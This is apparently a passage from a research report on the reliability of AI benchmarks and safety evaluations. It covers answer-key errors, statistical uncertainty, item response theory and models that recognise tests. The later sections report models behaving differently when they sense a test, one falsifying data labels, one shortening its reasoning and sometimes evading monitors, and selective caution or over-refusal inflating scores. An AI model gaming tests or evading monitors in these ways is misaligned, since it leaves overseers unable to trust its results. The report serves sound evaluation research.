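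The auditors selected 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found material faults in 59.4% of the problems. The most common fault, found in 35.5%, was tests that accept only one implementation. In one case the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, but the bug report doesn't mention that name, so many correct repairs fail. In another 18.8%, the tests check for work that the model wasn't asked to do. For example, one original repair fixed three bugs and the tests cover all three, but the task description mentions only one.

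The 59.4% covers only problems that a strong model found hard, so it can't be applied to the whole benchmark. If all the other problems are sound, about 82 of the 500, or 16%, are flawed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had earlier called the benchmark's error rate "relatively low", but its *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed".

Choosing the problems that a model fails is an efficient way to find tests that reject good repairs, but it will mostly miss tests that accept bad ones, because a bad repair that passes is counted as a success. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examines repairs that the automated grader had passed (a PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code). Four people who maintain three of the 12 projects reviewed repairs from a pool covering 95 of the 500 problems, and would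 have turned many of them down. A maintainer may reject working code for its style, so a rejection doesn't prove that the grader was wrong, but it does weaken the claim that a passing model can do a maintainer's job.

Contamination also distorts the scores. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the problem statement did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorised the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each could reproduce details of some problems or their official fixes. Because overly strict tests lower the scores while memorised answers raise them, the total alone cannot show whether it is too high or too low.

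OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of those broken, and a separate group of engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, which is between the two groups' results.

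Unlike the 59.4%, this percentage is a share of the whole public benchmark. But it is calculated as if every unflagged task were sound, and OpenAI does not report checking a random sample of them to see how many faults the filter missed. The two counts are also not fully independent, because the engineers could consult the filter's analysis after forming their first opinion.

The best model must have passed some broken tasks, equal to at least 7.7% of the benchmark, because it passed 80.3% of all tasks and at most 72.6% were sound, even by the lower count of broken tasks. Loose tests may explain part of this. They were the fault the engineers chose most often in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review with AI agents.

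OpenAI has a stake in these results, because they attribute some of its models' failures to flawed tests. But the published examples from SWE-bench Verified make that explanation easy to check, and the evidence of contamination makes OpenAI's own scores less credible.

### A random sample that missed most of the errors

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI developed with funding from OpenAI. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes precautions that go beyond those for most benchmarks. The problems were original and unpublished, their answers were hard to guess, and expert mathematicians reviewed each problem. Second reviews of a random sample found that about 1 in 20 problems needed correction. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* later put the known uncorrected error rate at 2% and assumed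 10% to be cautious.

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch released a second version in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

| Benchmark | How the auditors chose tasks | Faulty tasks found | Share of the whole set |
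|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) | The 138 that o3 did not solve consistently | About 82 | 16%, if the rest are sound |
| SWE-bench Pro (731 public tasks) | The 286 that an automated filter flagged | 200 or 249 | 27% or 34%, if the rest are sound |
| FrontierMath (350 problems) | All of them, with AI assistance and then human review | 147 | 42% |

Epoch's error rate of 1 in 20 came from a random sample, which is more representative than a selection of suspicious cases but doesn't help reviewers notice errors. If the true error rate in 2024 was also about 42%, the second reviewers caught roughly one error in eight. This estimate is rough because Epoch added problems after 2024 and may have counted errors differently. Still, audits vary in the share of errors they catch, so a low error count may only mean that the auditors missed many. The 42% could be too low for the same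 reason.

### Documentation, scores and rankings

FrontierMath would have done well on much of the checklist by Bean and colleagues, yet a large share of its problems still contained errors. Documentation shows what precautions the designers took, but not whether they worked. Similarly, GSM8K has questions written for the purpose and repeated runs, and Bean and colleagues call it a generally valid test of school mathematics. But models do markedly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because the old ones were in their training data.

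A flawed test can still rank models correctly. When Epoch corrected FrontierMath, scores rose for all models but the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to a summary of Epoch's announcement in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. This makes sense if most of the errors were wrong official answers, because every model that solved such a problem would have lost a point. Errors are more likely to change the rankings when they affect models differently. For example, a model that has memorised the official fix can pass an unfair coding test that a more capable model fails.

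A correct ranking may be enough for a developer who wants to know whether a new model is less capable than one already judged safe, but not for a rule that requires extra safeguards above a certain score. If 42% of the official answers are wrong, a model that solves every problem could score as low as 58%, and the developer would underestimate what it can do. OpenAI tracks coding ability as part of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, so such errors can affect safety decisions even when the benchmark wasn't built to test safety.

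### The cost of correcting a test

Scores on a corrected benchmark are not comparable with scores on the original version. Suppose an older model scored 40% on the original version and a newer one scores 66% on the corrected version. If the older model would have scored 60% on the corrected version, 20 of the 26 points of apparent progress come from the correction.

Testers can find out how an older model scores on a revised benchmark by running it again, but that costs money, and the developer may have withdrawn the model. Epoch initially published new FrontierMath scores only for a selection of notable models. Some revisions are cheaper to handle. If only the official answer to a question has changed, testers who kept the models' answers can regrade them, and if a problem has been removed, they can drop it from the old results. If the wording of a question has changed, they need a new run.

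Scores may not be comparable over time even when the tasks stay the same. Epoch runs 484 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems, and in February 2026 it significantly upgraded its harness. A rise in scores after that date could come from better models or the better harness.

Yu and colleagues recommend recording a benchmark's exact version and also revising the benchmark. Designers can do both if they freeze each version, publish a list of changes, and run several models on both the old and the new version. Epoch has kept the first version of FrontierMath available, so others can make this comparison.

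Leaving a benchmark's errors uncorrected keeps scores comparable over time, and it does little harm while models solve few problems. When FrontierMath was released, no leading model solved more than 2% of its problems, and correcting the answers would hardly have changed that. As scores rise, errors account for a growing share of the remaining failures. A model that solved every sound problem in SWE-bench Verified and none of the 82 faulty ones would score about 84%. The best reported score at the time of OpenAI's audit was 80.9%. By then, a gain of a few points could reflect better coding or more memorised answers.

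Correcting a benchmark's answer key can also move a model's score across a safety threshold. If a company requires extra safeguards for scores above 50%, and the correction raises its current model's score from 45% to 60%, the model has not become more dangerous. The company has to work out what ability the 50% was meant to represent, and whether the model already had that ability when it was released.

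## Statistical studies of precision and repeatability

A benchmark with a flawless answer key still gives a different score when someone reruns it or replaces its tasks with similar ones. Testers can calculate the likely size of these differences, but they first have to decide which kind of repetition matters to them.

### How far chance can move a score

The standard error of a proportion is the typical distance between an observed rate and the true one. For a failure rate p observed in n independent runs, it is

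SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

The coding agent in the restriction test broke a rule in four of 200 tasks, so p is 0.02 and the standard error is about 1 percentage point. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors each way, from about 0% to 4%. This approximation is crude with so few failures, and an exact calculation gives about 0.5% to 5%. If a company releases agents only when their breach rate is under 3%, 200 tasks are too few to determine whether this agent qualifies. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

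When a test finds no failures, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though the true failure rate is still uncertain. Testers instead calculate an upper bound, the highest failure rate at which a clean result would still have a 5% chance of occurring. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^300. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the upper 95% bound is about 1%. For n clean runs, the bound is approximately 3/n, so supporting a claim that a model fails less than once in 10,000 runs takes about 30,000 clean runs. For a widely used product, a 1% bound still allows for up to 10,000 failures in a million conversations.

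All of this assumes independent runs, and safety tests often break that assumption. Suppose that a team writes 30 templates and makes ten prompts from each by changing names and details. A model that handles one version well will probably handle the other nine, so the 300 results contain less information than 300 unrelated ones. Statisticians measure the loss by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

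where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

| Correlation within a template | Design effect | Effective sample | Upper bound after no failures in 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 55 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 10% |

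At a correlation of 0.5, the same failure-free result supports an upper bound of about 5.5% on the failure rate, whereas treating the prompts as independent would give 1%. Adding more prompts from the same templates hardly helps. Using 100 prompts per template, or 3,000 in total, raises the effective sample size only from 55 to 59, while 300 separate templates would bring the bound back to 1%. The bounds for correlated prompts are approximate because the design effect describes the variance of an average. The correlation must be estimated from other evidence, since 300 identical results cannot show whether failures would cluster.

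Either bound, 1% or 5.5%, holds only for the kinds of situation the team sampled. If all 30 templates are about office email, the result puts no limit on how often the agent would misbehave while administering a server.

### When the same task gives different results

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so an agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft US guidance on automated benchmarks, draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers ran each task five times and found that the same agent often got different outcomes under identical conditions.

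Two agents with the same average can therefore need different remedies. One agent might breach its restrictions every time in four particular tasks out of 200 and never in the others, while another has a 2% chance of a breach in every task. Both score about 2%, and a single run of each task can't distinguish them. The company can study the first agent's four tasks and keep it away from similar work. The second agent has no safe tasks, and over 50 jobs it has a 64% chance of at least one breach.

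The Princeton University researchers also report that accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while a combined measure of the models' consistency, robustness and predictability barely improved. They call the findings preliminary, and the models are now old. Their study also gives another reason to correct answer keys, which is that a wrong key makes a justifiably confident agent look overconfident. When the researchers removed tasks with known grading errors from a customer-service benchmark, almost all agents scored better at predicting their own success.

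### These questions, or all questions like them

A tester who reports 70% on a benchmark may mean that the model gets 70% on these questions, or that it would get about 70% on the larger set of questions they represent. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, calls the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy". NIST published the paper in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3.

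The best estimate of both is often the same number, but the uncertainty differs. Suppose a benchmark has n questions and the tester runs each one k times. Let W be the average variance between runs of the same question, and B the variance between questions in the model's true success rate. Then the squared standard errors are

benchmark accuracy: W / (nk)

generalized accuracy: W / (nk) + B / n.

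Suppose a model always answers 100 of 200 questions correctly and always fails the other 100. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 50%, because nothing changes from run to run. Its generalized accuracy has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, because another 200 questions might have included more or fewer that it can answer. Extra runs shrink only the W term, so the tester needs more questions to reduce the B term.

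With one run per question, the second line reduces to p(1 − p)/n, the variance behind the usual error bar. That error bar is therefore right for generalized accuracy and too wide for benchmark accuracy, which agrees with Keller and colleagues' results. They tested 22 frontier models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning puzzles) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). On GPQA-Diamond, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A claim that one model is better at science than another might therefore not hold for new questions, even if the testing was done correctly.

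Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, which estimate both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model. In the simplest version, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the AI model's ability plus the question's easiness, and the easiness values come from a normal distribution whose width the analyst estimates. The technique is old, and Mobility Engineering Technology's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* describes its use in military trials, where it lets analysts account for variation between days and still generalise beyond the days they observed. *Measuring LLM Effectiveness*, a statistician's talk, criticizes AI researchers for deriving error bars from scratch when mixed models already solve nearly all versions of the problem.

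In NIST's tests, mixed models gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy with narrower intervals, but required more assumptions. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, they also revealed that the difficulty labels question writers gave to GPQA-Diamond were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the AI models. The AI models scored about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one with logical arguments. On the table problems, they were more consistent from run to run, and the questions differed more in difficulty. This is a milder version of the contrast between the two kinds of agent in the previous example.

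All three benchmarks measure capability, but the distinction matters at least as much for safety, because a company deciding whether to release a model cares about how it will handle requests that nobody has written yet. However, generalized accuracy covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark. When designers pick tasks for convenience, as Bean and colleagues found that many do, they are not sampling from a definite larger set of tasks, and a statistical model cannot define that set for them.

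### What 192 models reveal about eight safety tests

A mixed model of this simple kind treats a question as merely easy or hard. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for examinations, also measures how sharply each question separates strong candidates from weak ones. In its two-parameter form, the chance that model m passes item j is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. A model whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time. If its ability then rises by one unit, its chance goes up to 88% on an item with a discrimination of 2, but only to 62% on an item with a discrimination of 0.5. The sharper item therefore tells the tester more, especially about models with abilities near its difficulty.

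*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied this formula to 192 models' answers to 5,255 items from eight safety benchmarks. Two of the four researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute. In their study, "ability" means whatever a benchmark rewards, which is often refusing a request. The researchers estimated each model's ability on each benchmark separately, then used the 134 models with complete scores to look for a smaller number of underlying factors.

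A single factor explained only 47% of the variation in abilities and fitted badly. Three factors explained 77%.

| Factor | Benchmarks that define it | Correlation with refusal strictness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, with OR-Bench-Hard in reverse | – |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer | 0.01 |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC | 0.65 |

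HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, correlate at 0.89, so running both adds little information over running one. OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous, correlates negatively with both, at between −0.67 and −0.77. Five of the eight benchmarks reward refusing harmful requests, so a developer could raise a simple average of all eight by making its model refuse almost everything. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues advise evaluators to report the factors separately and to justify the weights in any combined score.

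The names of the factors may not accurately describe what they measure. Do-Not-Answer tests refusal, but it groups with a test of truthfulness. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight tests scored by a program that searches for set phrases, so the "contextual harm" factor may partly reflect this shared scoring method. A variant of the analysis supports two factors, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot clearly choose between two and three. The 192 models also include related ones, such as the 36 from Alibaba's Qwen family. Models from one family, like prompts from one template, give less information than the same number of unrelated ones.

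The fitted curves also let testers shorten a benchmark by choosing each new item based on the model's answers so far. With about ten items chosen this way, the error in estimated scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard was 18–34% lower than with ten random items. With 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. Because the shortened test estimates the full benchmark's score, it also reproduces any fault in that score.

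Statistical methods can also detect models that change their behaviour during a test. The researchers told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, either throughout HarmBench or only on some items. A model that is cautious on only some items gives an improbable pattern of answers, passing hard items while failing easy ones. A check for such patterns, set to flag 10% of ordinary models, caught at least 80% of the selective cases but only 35% of the models that were cautious throughout. Comparing results with the model's earlier ability estimates caught 84% of the models that were cautious throughout.

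These rates come from models following an instruction, and a model that had learned to evade the check might escape detection more often. Even at these rates, most alarms would be false if the behaviour were rare. If ten of 1,000 models were selectively cautious, the check would catch about nine and would also flag about 99 ordinary ones. Comparison with earlier estimates is impossible for a new model, which has no earlier record, and an old record is useful only if the model behaved normally when testers made it.

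### Safety, general ability and size

*Safetywashing* (Ren and others, 2024) found that many safety scores rise with general capability. The paper describes a "jangle fallacy", in which people assume that two measures are different because they have different names. It gives TruthfulQA as an example of a safety-related dataset on which developers can raise scores without reducing overall risk. According to the paper, evaluators probably cannot prevent this by agreeing to adjust for capability, because a popular metric puts developers under pressure to ignore the agreement.

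Adjusting for general ability requires a measure of it, and researchers usually take the main factor that runs through many capability tests. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that this factor largely stands in for a model's size. His data are the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. An ordinary factor model treats each score as a weighted sum of hidden abilities plus error. Kearns's structured capabilities model adds an equation for each ability,

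ability = w × log(number of parameters) + remainder,

and links abilities to scores through an S-shaped curve that allows for lucky guesses. In this way size can influence ability without being the same thing.

The ordinary model produced one dominant factor with 72% of the variance that the tasks share, while the three largest factors in Kearns's model had 41%, 36% and 14%. The S-shaped curve seems to account for most of this difference. When Kearns added the curve to an ordinary factor model, with no information about size, the variance split almost identically, into 41%, 37% and 14%. This weakens his conclusion that the dominant factor was an artefact of size. When he removed the effect of size directly, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains a good part of what the tasks have in common but far from all of it.

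Kearns also tested whether his ability estimates could predict scores on a task that the statistical model had not used. They beat the leading alternative, which compresses the scores without a theory of measurement error, on 12 of 19 tasks, with an average squared error of 1.16 against 1.47. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it comes from a single task. The statistical model is a promising way to separate size from skill, but there is not yet good evidence that it predicts better. It would also be hard to apply to frontier models, because their developers seldom publish parameter counts.

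None of Kearns's tasks concerns safety, so testing whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides general ability requires other data. The eight-benchmark study helps, although none of its tests measures general ability. If all eight measured only general ability, one factor would have fitted the scores well, and OR-Bench-Hard scores would not have moved in the opposite direction from the others. Refusal strictness and truthfulness are also almost uncorrelated, so they can't both follow general ability closely. One of them still might, and *Safetywashing* gives some reason to suspect that truthfulness does.

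There is less evidence for tests of agents, and some early results did not hold when more models were added. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports that the correlation between one agent-safety measure and MMLU, a general knowledge test, was 0.85 across the first nine models but 0.16 across 20. An apparent trade-off between two safety measures also disappeared, as their correlation went from −0.64 across seven models to 0.02 across 18.

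The second reversal could easily be due to chance, since a correlation of −0.64 among seven models is compatible with true values from about −0.94 to 0.22. The first is harder to explain by chance alone. The interval around 0.85 for nine models runs from about 0.4 to 0.97, so those nine were probably an unusual group. Even with 20 models, the true correlation could be above 0.5, which is too uncertain to conclude that these tests are independent of capability.

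*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), the largest comparison, covers 56 benchmarks. It finds that benchmarks with the same capability label rank models similarly, while those with the same safety label often don't. This counts against the idea that all safety tests just measure capability. It also means that a developer can't use a single benchmark to show that a model is "safe" in some respect, because another benchmark with the same label might rank the model near the bottom.

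Low agreement between tests does not necessarily mean they are bad, because a word like "harmlessness" may cover several separate qualities. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) goes further and argues that validating safety benchmarks against one another is ill-posed because they target different harms. This seems right for a test about self-harm and one about malware, but it does not explain why two benchmarks meant to measure the same harm would disagree about which models are worse.

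### Repeating a test in another laboratory

So far, one team has done all the measuring. Another team may write a different harness, allow a different budget or interpret the scoring rules differently, and the usual error bars don't account for these differences.

Laboratories can get different results without either having made a mistake. If one laboratory finds breaches in 2% of 200 tasks and another finds them in 5% of 200 different tasks, the difference of 3 percentage points has a standard error of 1.8, and chance could easily produce it. If both ran the same 200 tasks, differences in task difficulty would cancel out, and the gap would be stronger evidence that they had done something differently.

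The second team must also make sure it has the same model, because companies that host models can change the software behind a name without announcing it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers from 16 hosted models a second time, on 500 items each, and compared them with earlier records. They identified 13 of 14 distinct models after allowing for hosted models not exactly reproducing their own answers.

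Government institutes have run three joint testing exercises. In the first, a pilot, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes documented its members' methods and ran a model on two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the second exercise, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes the third, which tested agents on fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information.

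These exercises have probably improved shared methods more than they have shown how closely laboratories agree. The network's account of the pilot deliberately focuses on procedure rather than test results. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that three members ran the cybersecurity tests in the third exercise. Three laboratories can reveal a large disagreement, but they are too few to measure the typical one. With three results, the true spread between laboratories could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the observed spread.

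In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. Each company used its own tests, so neither repeated the other's work. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's part, in which an AI auditor held about 1,250 long conversations with each model and another AI scored them. The auditor worked from 250 starting prompts that the researchers call fairly arbitrary. They therefore say that the absolute scores are meaningless but that clear differences between models are generally meaningful.

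The conversations are also clustered by prompt. If they are evenly divided, each prompt has five conversations. With the correlation of 0.5 used earlier, the 1,250 conversations then give about as much precision as 420 independent ones.

OpenAI (2025) likewise warns against exact comparisons. One of its tests reused attacks that people had found while probing OpenAI's own models, which gives Anthropic's Claude models an advantage because nobody had searched for their particular weaknesses. In a jailbreak test, Claude appeared to do worse than OpenAI's o3, but the difference disappeared once OpenAI accounted for the automated grader's mistakes. OpenAI also usually tested Claude with extended reasoning on, whereas Anthropic left it off.

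The two reports measured different kinds of refusal, so their findings can both be true, and neither is a failed replication of the other. OpenAI measured how often models declined to answer factual questions they might get wrong. It found that Claude models declined up to 70% of the questions, far more than OpenAI's o3 did. Anthropic measured how often models turned down harmless work because it looked dangerous. It found that o3 did this more often than any other model, in about 4% of conversations, compared with under 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.

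The two companies' reports agree that o3 behaved relatively well in contrived situations. Anthropic judged it to be at least as well aligned as its own models, and it was among the two best models in OpenAI's tests for scheming. The agreement makes this finding more credible, because the companies designed their tests separately and Anthropic had no commercial reason to flatter a competitor. But the finding is a broad impression, without a number that a third laboratory could try to reproduce.

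### Secret tests and public claims

An outside team can't repeat a test if the developer withholds the prompts, the scoring rules and the exact model version. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidential inversion" in which the claims with the largest consequences are often the hardest to check. Its example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was released in April 2026 with a technical report, a risk assessment and independent evaluations. Outsiders still could not reproduce the main safety claims.

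One proposal would have NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, require authors to list each safety claim, state which version of the system they tested and under what conditions, and report the uncertainty of every number. Each claim would fall into one of three tiers. By default, authors would publish everything another team needs to rerun the test. If publication would be dangerous, a confidential panel would inspect the material instead. If confidential inspection is also impossible, authors could mention the result as background but not as evidence that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release.

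The main objection is that some tests are themselves hazardous. A good test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon contains detailed questions about making one, and perhaps the answers. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that medical ethics boards and reviewers of classified research already examine material that they can't publish. This meets the objection in principle, but the proposed panel would have only five to seven members and take at most five papers in each conference cycle. The standard would also apply only to papers submitted to the conference, and companies make many of their safety claims in their own release documents.

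Publication can also spoil a harmless test through contamination. The proposal deals with this less well. It lists security, privacy, legal and misuse risks as grounds for confidential review, but not contamination. However, even its public tier accepts substitutes for the original dataset, which may allow authors to withhold some questions.

NIST announced an evaluation programme in July 2026 that tests models on data their developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Hiding the data keeps memorised answers from inflating scores, but it also prevents outsiders from spotting errors in the answer key. OpenAI could find the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro because they were public. With a hidden benchmark, someone with access has to check the tasks, and everyone else has to trust that they did it well.

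## Experiments on models that recognise a test

A model can recognise that it is being tested even if it has never seen the questions before, and this may not change its behaviour. Researchers therefore have to determine separately whether a model recognised the test and whether doing so changed its behaviour. They have much more data on recognition, because reading a transcript is easier than changing whether a model recognises a test.

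### How researchers tell whether a model noticed

The simplest method is to ask models which transcripts come from tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) did this with 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUC of 0.83, which means it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. People doing the same task reached an AUC of 0.92.

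Asking a model whether it is being tested introduces the idea, so a model that answers correctly may never have considered it while working. The answers can also be overconfident. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate the realism of transcripts from 0 to 10. The ratings of real conversations fell into two clusters, and the model sometimes confidently labelled real coding sessions as tests.

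Evaluators can read a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises a test, without prompting it to consider whether it is being tested. Usually another model reads the reasoning and flags any remarks about being tested. Developers often publish how frequently such remarks occur in their system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. This rate excludes cases in which the model notices the test but doesn't write that down.

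Searching for the word "test" can also miss cases where a model recognises a test and writes this down in unusual words. In OpenAI's study of metagaming, Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that o3 increasingly used terms such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever was judging it, and they needed extensive manual review to spot this. In five of the tests, the model also wrote "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organisation, more often than "OpenAI", generally in connection with deception, evaluation or alignment.

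Models can be wrong when they say they are being tested. Kissane and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 harmful requests that real people had sent to chatbots. Both models sometimes wrote that they were being tested, in about 1% of cases overall.

Researchers can also use a probe or a similar tool to look for signs of test recognition in a model's internal activity. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites results from Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, which describes that activity in words. The descriptions showed signs of test recognition in about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and 16% of a test for destructive coding, compared with under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share.

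The low rate in real conversations suggests few false alarms, but ordinary chats are very different from self-contained programming problems. The tool may be responding partly to the style of those problems, so real coding sessions would be a fairer comparison. An internal signal also shows only that the model represents something about its situation, and the model might never act on it.

Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that models recognise tests internally much more often than they say so. This is plausible, but their figures don't establish how much more often, because the rate at which Claude Opus 4.7 says it recognises a test, about 9%, comes from a different test than the internal rate.

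### Rates for recent models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, which tested the model for strategic deception and sabotage in six environments. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports how often an earlier Anthropic model recognised tests. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, found that several Chinese models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, recognise safety tests and adjust their behaviour.

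| Model | What the testers counted | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3, part-way through training | Reasoning that mentions an alignment test | 2% at first, 20.6% later | OpenAI |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Calling out the tester or refusing to answer | About 13% | Transformer |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Stated awareness in one alignment test | About 9% | Vishwarupe and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | Stated awareness in Apollo's tests | 27.7% | OpenAI |
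| GPT-6 Astra | The same, at the same reasoning effort | 41.1% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same, at the maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% | OpenAI |
| Kimi K2.6 | Neo Research's score for evaluation awareness | 60% | Constantin |

Most of these rates can't be compared, because the testers used different scenarios and counted different things. Kimi K2.6's 60% isn't evidence that it notices tests more often than GPT-6 Astra. Even a single model's rate can vary widely between tests. During the same training, o3's stated awareness rose to 20.6% in alignment tests but stayed at zero in capability tests.

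GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are the most useful models to compare, since Apollo tested both at the same reasoning effort. Apollo could not compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model just before it, because Apollo had no access to Sol's reasoning.

The trend seems to have continued. On his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. He infers that, unless OpenAI changes course, future Astra models will always recognise when they are being tested. Three successive models are weak evidence for that prediction, but testers would be sensible to assume it is correct when planning next year's evaluations.

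A good test result can be weak evidence of a model's alignment if the model is highly aware that it is being tested. In one of Apollo's tests, a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction, because the model was so aware of being tested and the testing lasted only three days.

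The rate at which models say they are being tested may also become less informative as they gain control over what they write. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could control its written reasoning much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In one evaluation, telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning could make it write disproportionately less, and it occasionally evaded monitors that saw only its reasoning. If a later model's stated awareness falls from 50% to 5%, testers will need other evidence to tell whether the model recognises fewer tests or just mentions them less often.

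### Changing what the model believes

Suppose an agent breaks a restriction in 1% of the runs where it mentions a test and in 6% of the others. The difference could come from the agent recognising the test, but the runs may also differ in other ways. For example, a poorly designed test is easier to recognise and also gives the agent less reason to break the restriction. To show that the agent's belief that it is being tested affects its behaviour, experimenters have to change that belief and keep everything else the same.

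In 2025, Apollo and OpenAI studied how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour by altering its written reasoning. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, the model misbehaved covertly more often when reasoning about the test was suppressed, and less often when such reasoning was added. Because the effect ran in both directions, it is hard to explain as a side effect of altering the text.

OpenAI and Apollo trained models not to scheme, which reduced covert behaviour but also made the models more aware of their situation. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising tests better. If so, the improvement would be smaller when they see no sign of a test. The experiment's edits, which removed the suspicion of being tested, don't show how much of the improvement came from test recognition, because an edited test still differs from real use.

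Experiments that edit a model's reasoning can misjudge how much the belief that it is being tested affects its behaviour. The model may still hold that belief after researchers delete the sentence that expressed it, so the experiment can underestimate the effect. Inserting a sentence about being tested can lead to an overestimate, because the sentence may remind the model of the rules and improve its behaviour even if the model never believed it.

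Anthropic researchers tried to change Claude Sonnet 4.5's belief that it was being tested. During training, they had seen some of the model's features (patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts) grow stronger, including ones for "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety". These features were active when the researchers gave the model a series of emails designed to lure it into blackmail. The researchers then suppressed them using activation steering, which alters the model's internal activity while it runs. According to Transformer, the model's stated awareness of being tested dropped significantly, and in some cases misaligned behaviour increased.

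With the features suppressed, the model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness of being tested seems to explain only part of its improvement. Anthropic also doubts that the model was trying to deceive anyone, and suggests that recognising a test may simply prompt the model to apply its ethical principles. Even if this is right, the test result is still an unreliable guide to real use, because a model that needs such a prompt to behave well won't always get one.

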